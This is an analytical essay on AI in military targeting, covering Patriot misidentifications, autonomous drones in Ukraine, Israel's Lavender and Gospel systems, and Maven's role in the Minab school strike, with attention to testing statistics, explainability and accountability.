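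Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would be an excellent test result. But Patriot fired at only nine real missiles, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes that killed friendly airmen. When a weapon encounters thousands of harmless objects for every real target, it can misidentify very few of them and still be wrong in a large share of its attacks.

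### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine still leave the choice of target to a pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. It carries a small computer with a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The pilot steers towards a target, selects it and waits for a red flash, which means the drone has locked on. The drone can then fly up to 500 metres to the target by itself, so jamming the radio link at that point makes little difference.

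By a strict definition this isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. The pilot also chooses before the AI acts, so he is less likely to accept a bad recommendation than an analyst who sees the software's recommendation before deciding. But his choice has to remain correct until impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time the car could pass behind a tree and the drone could lock on to a different car afterwards.

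Other drones can do more without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with a drone company's spokesman, mentions the Bumblebee, from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone's AI helps it pick out and steer to a particular target, and it can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

A few drones have gone into combat with no link to an operator. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts a test near Bakhmut in 2024, in which Ukrainians launched ten quadcopters that sent back no video. The engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. His account is the only public evidence for the test. If he is right, the people who launched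 the drones chose an area and the software chose what to attack there.

Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets. Yet Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets themselves. Perhaps the rule has an exception for tests.

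On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone called a Molniya exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. It had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for an operator's commands on these drones, only a camera and an Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The drone that exploded had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The investigators believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where it picks out its final target by itself.

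The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but not the wreckage of this one. Still, the drone's radio silence and lack of an antenna make it hard to see how anyone could have been steering it. Russia also seems to have moved beyond a single experiment. Three days before the attack, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that the drones might evade early-warning detectors.

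The network may not have misidentified anything. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up before it reached the tanks. A heat map of how the network recognised propane tanks would therefore not explain these three deaths. If everything had worked, the drone would have attacked gas tanks at a city petrol station, which might have killed more people.

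The most useful thing the investigators recovered was a list of the categories of object the drone was trained to attack, which they could read because the computer's memory wasn't encrypted. The list shows what somebody wanted the drone to hit, though not how the neural network tells a propane tank from a water boiler.

### Where an explanation can still help

While designing such a drone, engineers can use heat maps to look for irrelevant cues like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. For instance, a network that learned to find propane tanks may respond to any pale cylinder, which engineers can check by putting a water tank in front of the camera.

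Besides examining the network, a weapons reviewer needs to ask how the drone avoids buildings, what it does when it finds nothing to attack, and whether it can change targets after locking on. Much of this behavior may come from ordinary code that its programmers can explain. A reviewer of Patriot could have run records of friendly aircraft landing in Kuwait through its classification rules and counted how many were misclassified as missiles. That would have tested the situation in which the Tornado crew died, without firing anything.

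The person who chooses the area and type of target needs the engineers' findings as a short list of limits. For example, she might read that the drone confuses tractors with light armoured vehicles when it sees them from above, and that nobody has tested it after dark. If farmers are working in the area, she has a reason not to launch.

The Lupynis pilot can look at the object his drone has locked on to before he hands over control, and a label beside it would show whether the network has recognised the tank he meant or a tractor next to it. Once the link is gone, only the drone's software can act on a warning sign. Engineers could program the drone to steer into empty ground if its score for the target fell below a limit or the scene looked too unlike its training pictures, but this would fail whenever the network was confidently wrong.

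In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) worries that weapons that use machine learning respond to countless features of their surroundings. This makes a mistake hard to explain if an investigator has the network but doesn't know what its camera saw. She can test the network on a thousand pictures of buses, and it may identify them all correctly if the mistake depended on a shadow or reflection that lasted half a second. With the last few images from the camera, she could reproduce the mistake and change one thing at a time to find the cause.

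### How far trials can replace an explanation

If people can't work out from a weapon's insides how it will behave, they can try it many times. Suppose a drone fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula that earlier gave a handler's chance of never having seen a fault. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

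(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen at most about one time in 20. The 1 per cent is an upper limit, and the drone may fail far less often than once in 300 flights. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

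Even one failure raises the limit considerably:

| Trials | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.008% | 0.010% |

The last row gives roughly the number of error-free flights needed to show that a weapon is wrong less than once in 20,000 flights, about the rate at which Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq. That is more flights than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Trials can rule out a high error rate, but they can rarely show that the rate is low enough for a weapon that will encounter huge numbers of harmless objects.

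Cheap drones make large numbers of trials possible. The Fourth Law, the company behind the Lupynis, tests its drones every day, and a test drone without explosives can fly again. At ten flights a day, 300 trials take a month and 3,000 take ten months.

The conditions of the trials matter more than their number. When NPR's reporter visited, the company's drone was chasing an old car along a dirt road. Three hundred flights at that car would show that the drone can follow it, which may be all the team wanted to know that day. They would provide almost no evidence about whether the drone attacks buses, because no bus was there. To put an upper limit on how often it makes that mistake, testers have to fly it near many different buses, in different light and from different angles. Thirty flights past one bus in the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 30, because the conditions barely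 change.

The 3/*n* rule also covers only conditions like those of the trials. A drone might fail in 0.2 per cent of flights over bare ground and 20 per cent over snow. If its maker tests it only in summer, over bare ground, it has a 55 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. But if a tenth of its missions are over snow, its real failure rate is about 2.2 per cent, more than twice the 1 per cent limit that the trials seemed to establish.

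An explanation can partly make up for this by helping testers choose which conditions to try, such as snow if the network relies on the ground around a vehicle. Without an explanation, testers have to guess which conditions matter, and they would need 300 error-free trials in each to support a claim of "below 1 per cent" everywhere.

An enemy can deliberately recreate the conditions that cause a fault, so one that turns up once in 10,000 ordinary flights may turn up every time after he has found it. He can build a wooden tank that attracts every drone of that model, and if he puts it next to a house, he endangers the people inside. Trials against people who are paid to fool the drone would help somewhat, but even if one team never fools it, a cleverer team might still fool it every time.

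Retraining a network weakens the evidence from earlier trials, just as it makes a handler's experience a less reliable guide. Strictly speaking, the new version has no track record. Testing it on footage from those trials is quick and worth doing, as long as engineers haven't trained it on the same footage.

Testing many versions of a poor weapon can also make it look good. Suppose a company produces 20 versions that all fail 1 per cent of the time, and gives each one up to 300 trials. Each has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63 per cent. If the company reports only that version's result, the buyer will think it is safer than the others. Reviewers should therefore ask for every version's trials, including those of the versions that failed.

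Patriot's later tests suggest that scripted trials can hide operators' mistakes. The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches crews to question the system's labels. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those in Iraq still occurred during tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they hadn't trained for.

### What to demand of these weapons

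An armed force that can't explain a drone's choices during its flight can still be required to know the drone's limits. It should record in writing the places and seasons in which testers have tried that version, the objects the drone confuses, and the failure rate the trials support in each place and season. A blank entry for snow is useful too, because it shows that testers haven't tried that version in snow. For Patriot, one sentence about landing aircraft with dead transponders might have helped the crew more than a manual on the whole system.

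The force should also restrict where and for how long the drone may search, because the risk of a mistake grows with the number of civilian vehicles it passes. If a drone has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target, and these chances are independent, it will make at least one such mistake in 5 per cent of flights past five civilian vehicles and 87 per cent of flights past 200. Suppose that after 3,000 trials without a mistake the chance per vehicle is 0.1 per cent. The drone would still make at least one mistake in 18 per cent of flights past 200 vehicles, a higher rate than the less accurate drone's on flights past five.

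Time limits work the same way. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random about once an hour, the chance that one appears is 8 per cent in the next five minutes and 63 per cent in the next hour. A commander who checked the area before launch can reasonably rely on that check for a few minutes. Under restrictions of this kind, the operator in Zaporizhzhia would have had to break a clear rule to launch his attack. The attack would have been unacceptable under any such restriction, since he had chosen a petrol station in a city.

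Records are harder to keep because the weapon normally destroys itself. The unit that launches it can keep much of what an investigator needs, including a copy of the network, the list of target categories, the score required for an attack, the permitted area and time, and the name of whoever approved the launch. Only the last images and the network's scores for them have to be recorded on board.

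The Russian computers show that a record can sometimes survive, since some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. But a force can't rely on its weapons failing, and a tougher recorder adds weight and cost. The force could send a second drone to film some of the attacks, or at least inspect the area afterwards, as the Ukrainians did at Bakhmut. An inspection can show what the drones hit, but not what their software had identified it as.

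An army will want to encrypt the drone's computer so that its enemy can't copy the software or learn how to fool it, but encryption also makes attacks harder to investigate. If the Russians had encrypted this one, Ukrainian investigators probably couldn't have learned what the drone had been looking for. A reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the network but leave a short readable record of the permitted target categories and area. The enemy would learn something from the record, but mostly things it could work out from the attacks.

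Somebody must also answer for the launch, but it is fair to hold a person responsible only if they had written limits and the power to refuse. After the F/A-18 accident, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. The officer gave the order, but others had chosen automatic mode, improvised the standby arrangement and decided how crews should train. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew in the Tornado case had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. In that case, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever approved the broad criteria and the training.

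The same division of responsibility would suit a drone. The person who launches it answers for the area, the time and the type of target, which she chose and could understand. The people who approved it answer for the claim that it works within its written limits. If it attacks a bus in conditions that the card listed as tested and safe, the reviewers and makers have to explain why. If the attack happens at night and nobody had tested the drone at night, the person who launched it has to explain.

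The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The summary it released didn't say why the Patriot batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said of the soldiers, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

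## Lavender and the scoring of people as targets in Gaza

Patriot had to tell missiles from aircraft, which fly differently. But a member of an armed group at home with his family may look just like a civilian neighbour, so software meant to identify him has to use data about his phone, contacts and movements. Israel's army reportedly used such software, called Lavender, in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

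*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI that generates targets. They said that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said that the system marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

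At first, officers used the scores only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then approved the use of whole lists. From then on, the sources said, officers didn't have to find out why Lavender had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks.

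Other programs tracked the men marked as targets and alerted officers when the men came home, and the air force then bombed the house. One source said the army allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 20. According to B., the limit fell to five for a time and then rose again.

### What the army says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that it didn't list people cleared for attack. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also compared the software to a glorified Excel sheet. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's additional restrictions. Commanders must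 then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm.

Some of this is compatible with what the officers said they did, since a directive only sets out what analysts should do. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Much of the dispute is therefore about how carefully people checked those targets afterwards.

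The army's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Colonel Yoav", who ran the AI centre of the army's intelligence Unit 8200, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though people made the final decisions. The army first used the tool in Gaza in May 2021. The tool may not have been Lavender, but it clearly made predictions about people.

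The officers' accounts don't entirely agree either. One officer, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a massive scale only in the first week or two, then stopped in order to save bombs. Others date the approval of Lavender's lists to about the end of that period, and one said the tracking programs began to cover everyone on the lists a few weeks later. We therefore can't tell how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, or how many it attacked because of a score.

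### What has emerged since

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off cloud services to Unit 8200 after +972 Magazine revealed that the army was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on the company's servers. This supports what the officers said about the scale of the surveillance, but not what they said about the scores.

A year later Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for expected civilian deaths. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that intelligence officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system fed by thousands of hacked phones. They say that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger an air strike. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers. But they explain in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they had already published some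 of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film isn't fully independent confirmation of the 2024 report.

The IDF categorically rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF later specifically denied letting AI select targets or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths.

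| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The army combines surveillance data on individuals in software | Its own statement | Established |
| It has ranked people by their likeness to known militants | An officer's lecture | Established for 2021, though the army denied in 2024 that it uses such a system |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people, and about 10 per cent were errors | Anonymous officers | Alleged; the army denies having a kill list |
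| Officers checked only that a junior target was male | Anonymous officers | Disputed; the army says analysts must examine each target |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two anonymous officers | Disputed; the army says it assesses each strike individually |

Outsiders can't settle the disputed rows. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says that nobody has been able to document how far the army combined these tools with other methods.

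### From likeness to a score

Woodcock and Rehak, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), explain how such a score could be made. Taylor Woodcock is a legal scholar and Rainer Rehak a computer scientist. Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which is for cases where engineers have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed examples of anything else. It would go roughly like this:

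1. Collect records on everyone, such as phone locations, calls, payments, video and family ties.
2. Label the people whom intelligence staff already know to be militants.
3. Train a model to tell these people from everyone else, allowing for the fact that "everyone else" includes militants nobody has found yet.
4. Score the whole population by likeness to the known militants, and choose a threshold.

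A book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of features that might raise a person's score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name.

The third step needs an assumption that is easy to miss. If the known militants are a random sample of all militants, then

P(known | pattern) = *k* × P(militant | pattern),

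where *k* is the share of militants the army already knows. Suppose *k* is a fifth, and 16 per cent of people with a certain pattern of calls are on the list of known militants. Then 80 per cent of people with that pattern are militants. But if the pattern is typical of commanders, and the army already knows half of the commanders, the true figure is only 32 per cent. B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so the known ones were probably not a random sample. A score of 80 could therefore mean a chance well above or below 80 per cent.

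The training labels were reportedly loose too. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on them would give high scores to people who communicate like rescue workers. Heat maps and feature weights wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model would be correctly matching people to its examples. Someone would have to check who the examples were.

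The 10 per cent error rate may understate the share of marked people who didn't belong to Hamas's military wing. The staff who checked the sample were apparently checking "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. The error rate also depends on the threshold for marking someone, which B. said officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. In an invented example, a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them in error. Lowering it adds 17,000 people, 40 per cent of them in error. The list then contains 8,800 errors among 37,000 people, or about 24 per cent, but officers still remember the 10 per cent rate from the earlier sample.

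Errors are also hard to discover after a strike. When the wrong man is arrested, an interrogator can at least find out and let him go. The Lieber Institute reports whistleblowers' claims that facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to arrests and interrogations.

### What an explanation of one score should contain

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional man called Christo. Software rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold. An analyst has three minutes to read the evidence the software lists. She runs out of time, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

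The first two columns below come from the story. The third is invented, and shows what Christo's analyst would also need to know.

| What raised the score | Source and age | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Six calls to enemy soldiers | Phone company, last two weeks | His brother is a soldier |
| About 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts are enemy soldiers | Facebook, no date | Many of his schoolmates joined up |
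| Three trips near an army base | Hacked street cameras, recent weeks | He drives past it to work |
| Two posts that seem to support the enemy army | Facebook, last three months, machine-translated | He was mourning a friend |

The source matters because the analyst may be reading a bad translation, and the age matters because a fact may stay in the file long after it stops being true. The column of innocent explanations is the most useful. If Christo's brother is a soldier stationed at the base, that could account for the calls, the trips and some of the Facebook contacts. A method like SHAP would still give each feature its own share of the score, so the analyst might think she had several independent pieces of evidence when she had only one.

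She would also need to know how often the software is wrong about people with similar evidence against them. Suppose it marks 600 people partly because of intercepted orders and is wrong about 5 per cent of them. It marks another 100 only because of whom they know and is wrong about 40 per cent of them. Overall, it is wrong about 70 of the 700, or 10 per cent, but that average greatly understates the chance of error for a man in the second group.

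Finally, the explanation has to give the analyst reason to believe that the data belong to this man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice would catch the mistake only if the new owner was a woman. An explanation could faithfully describe why the phone's records produced a high score, and the bomb could still kill someone who had been carrying the phone for a week. A line such as "Last confirmed holder: seven months ago" would be more useful than any feature weight.

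A drawback of better explanations of this kind is that they require more data. Lahmann (2025), in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare*, argues that Israel can use the law's demands on targeting to justify constant surveillance of Palestinians. A rule that every score must rest on fresh, well-sourced evidence could also be used to justify watching everybody. An army could instead respond to missing evidence by not attacking.

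### Why a true explanation is not yet a reason to attack

Suppose the data are accurate and a faithful explanation shows that Christo's score is high because he calls the same people and travels to the same places as known soldiers. This is a correlation, but whether he is a lawful target depends on what he is or what he is doing. The IDF itself states that members of organised armed groups and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets. Saito and Godsoe (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Operations*, state that civilians are protected from direct attack unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross test, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do enough military harm, causes that harm directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. Frequently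 changing phones meets none of these conditions.

Whether a civilian is a lawful target also depends on when he is attacked. Carrying ammunition on Monday doesn't by itself make him a lawful target in his bed on Thursday. A score based on months of behaviour can't show what he is doing at the moment of attack, and according to the officers, the army preferred to attack people at home at night.

The law is less strict about when members of an armed group may be attacked, but people disagree about who counts as a member. The Red Cross includes only those with a continuous combat function, while some governments include more people. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who isn't paid by Hamas but helps it with all sorts of things is an operative. Whoever labels the training data answers this legal question for everyone the software scores, probably without consulting a lawyer.

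Soldiers have always inferred a person's status from signs such as a uniform or a rifle, and Wolf allows for this by distinguishing signs that someone is a target from the facts that make him one. Some correlations may be very good evidence, but a high probability isn't always enough to justify an attack. Suppose an army knows that 90 of the 100 men in a yard are fighters, but not which 90. Each man has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter. If that justified attacking one of them, it would justify attacking them all, including the ten civilians the army knows are among them.

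Now suppose a lookout whose reports are right nine times in ten says he saw a particular man fire a rocket. The probability is the same, but the lookout's report depends on what the man did, since he probably wouldn't have made it if the man hadn't fired. Lavender's evidence seems to lie between the two cases. A target's calls were his own (if the phone was), but they might have been the same if he had been a policeman or a fighter's cousin. An analyst can ask of any explanation whether the evidence would look different if the man were innocent. If it wouldn't, she needs other evidence, such as a sighting of him with a weapon.

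Judged only by deaths, the two kinds of evidence are equal, because acting on either kills one civilian in ten, and no reason for an attack makes up for a bad error rate. But the lookout's report, unlike the man's resemblance to the army's examples, gives the army something to check and, if attackers owe a justification to the people they attack, something to tell his family. Lavender's reported use is also hard to reconcile with the rule in Additional Protocol I, which Israel hasn't joined, that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. One officer said of the procedure for uncertain cases, "you know that statistically it's fine".

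### Gospel and its buildings

Israel's other well-known targeting system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes structures such as buildings, tunnels and bridges as targets. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, found that the army used Gospel to refill its stock of targets quickly, and that the system could generate hundreds more. Rehak says Gospel classifies buildings by use, but that much less is known about it than about Lavender.

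It should be easier to explain why a building is a target than why a person is. A building becomes a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The explanation could include a photograph, taken that morning, of a rocket launcher on the roof, which an analyst could check. Keeping a launcher there is a military use of the building, so the feature that raised the building's score could also be part of the legal reason for attacking it.

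This advantage disappears if the software proposes a block of flats because a man with a high score lives there. The explanation for the building then depends on the explanation for the man and has the same problems. Neither explanation covers the families living downstairs. Still, a mistake about a person means planning to kill a civilian, while a mistake about an empty building may kill nobody.

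### Whether explanations would have restrained the strikes

If Abraham's sources are right, there is a good case that explanations would have saved lives. The officers were not required to ask why Lavender had marked a man. An officer who read that a man's contacts were mostly ambulance crews, or that nobody had confirmed who held the phone, might have refused to approve the strike. A person could have recognised most of the errors the sources describe.

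The reply is that policy decided the outcome. Officers with 20 seconds per target wouldn't have read an explanation, and superiors who were shouting for more targets wouldn't have welcomed refusals. Given the reported limits on civilian deaths, even perfect explanations would probably have done little. At 15 civilians per strike, one of the reported limits, ten strikes would kill 150 civilians in addition to the targets. If one target was a man wrongly marked as a militant, an explanation that exposed the error would save him and the 15 civilians near him, but the other 135 would still die.

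| What the army does | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| Carries out all ten strikes | 151 |
| Uses explanations to find the mistake, and cancels that strike | 135 |
| Finds the mistake, and attacks a real militant on the list instead | 150 |
| Ignores explanations, but allows only five civilian deaths per strike | At most 51 |

These numbers are upper bounds, since many strikes will have killed fewer people. But the comparison strongly supports the reply. The third row may be the most realistic, because one officer said that when an attack was called off, they moved on to the next name, and that "the targets never end". Explanations become more important as the limit on civilian deaths gets stricter. If the army allowed no civilian deaths beside a junior militant, the wrongly marked man would be the only civilian killed, and a perfect explanation would save him.

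The technology still mattered. The opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that Israel's leaders wanted mass killing from the start and that AI supplied the means. It cites a press account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets. Five weeks into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Whether or not Ben Daniel is right about intent, he is probably right that analysts couldn't have approved people at this rate by the old methods, which Abraham's sources describe as long and complicated. But the army needed the software for its speed. A fully explainable Lavender that was equally fast would have served the same policy, and might have made officers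 more comfortable with it. B. already found that the machine's coldness "made it easier".

Explanations could have made more difference earlier. The army reportedly approved the lists only after checking a sample, so someone senior wanted evidence that Lavender worked. If the staff had sorted that sample by score, by occupation and by the features behind each score, they might have seen that the errors clustered among rescue workers and people with second-hand phones. The officials approving the system had days rather than seconds to consider such a finding. They could have excluded those groups or forbidden officers to lower the threshold, though they might also have ignored the finding.

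A duty to read explanations would also have slowed the strikes. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer check in under three weeks. With half an hour for each man, they would probably have found many of the borrowed phones even without any explanations from the software.

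## Maven and the strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the data company Palantir. Officials say that an old record listed the school as a military site, and that some of Maven's users expected the software to detect outdated records. They don't blame a neural network for misidentifying the school. Mistakes about buildings, which stay in place, should be easier to catch than mistakes about the people Lavender scored, whose phones and habits can change in a week.

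### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that first sent AI into the field in December 2017. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes the project's two main parts. One is a set of recognisers trained on drone video and other imagery to find people, vehicles and objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one screen. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

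Press accounts suggest that target preparation goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence staff enter a site in a database and record what they think it is.
2. Targeting staff load candidate sites into Maven.
3. Maven combines these records with other data, recommends which sites to attack first, and helps to choose the weapons.
4. Staff review the recommendations and put together a strike package.
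5. Commanders approve the attack.

People therefore decide what goes into the database, what goes into Maven, and what the military finally attacks. The accounts contain no information about who approved the school as a target or what that person could see on the screen. Their information about Maven's role comes mostly from officials. For example, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

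Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. But because Maven only provides decision support, the rules on autonomous weapons that governments are discussing in Geneva wouldn't cover it.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that became public in 2024 showed that Maven's recognisers identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Their accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may be much better, but a better recogniser would not have saved the school if nobody ran it on a recent image of the site.

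### The strike

The school had begun sending children home because the war had started. Many parents were still on their way when the first missile hit at about 11.20 a.m. A Red Crescent doctor later said that the principal and a teacher had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit that part of the building too.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided munitions and that these had not gone astray. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. The missiles seem to have worked as their users intended, so their behaviour needs no explanation, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

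Estimates of the dead differ:

| Source | Date | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The Guardian | Early March | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 11 March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The figure of 175 comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the others from Airwars's incident record (2026). Iranian officials first reported a few dozen deaths, then far more, and finally lowered the total. The state of the bodies may explain some of these changes, since an Iranian health official said about 40 per cent could not be identified at first. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed, although many reports call the school a girls' school. His total also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver,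 a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and a six-month-old fetus.

Airwars adds a name from a government's list to its minimum death toll only after finding an independent source for it, so 157 is probably the best lower limit available. At least 95 other people were wounded.

### How a school stayed on the list

The fullest account of the mistake is Bloomberg's investigation, published on 18 September 2026, which Torpey (2026) summarises for Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that was still unpublished in late November.

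US databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, however, the school seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base next door. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who prepared the strike never saw the note.

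Staff loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that some people at US Central Command, which ran the war, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old records or contradictions. It isn't clear why they expected this.

Few people were left to catch the error by other means. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had lost about 90 per cent of their staff in recent years, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody on these teams reviewed the school before the attack. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, seven weeks after Hegseth's AI strategy called for more speed. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for further checks.

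The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. Common Dreams, reporting the same story, gives the reason as "expediency".

All of this comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts have sometimes differed. In March, one source told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. That month, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to the kind of human error common in war.

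Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data's quality.

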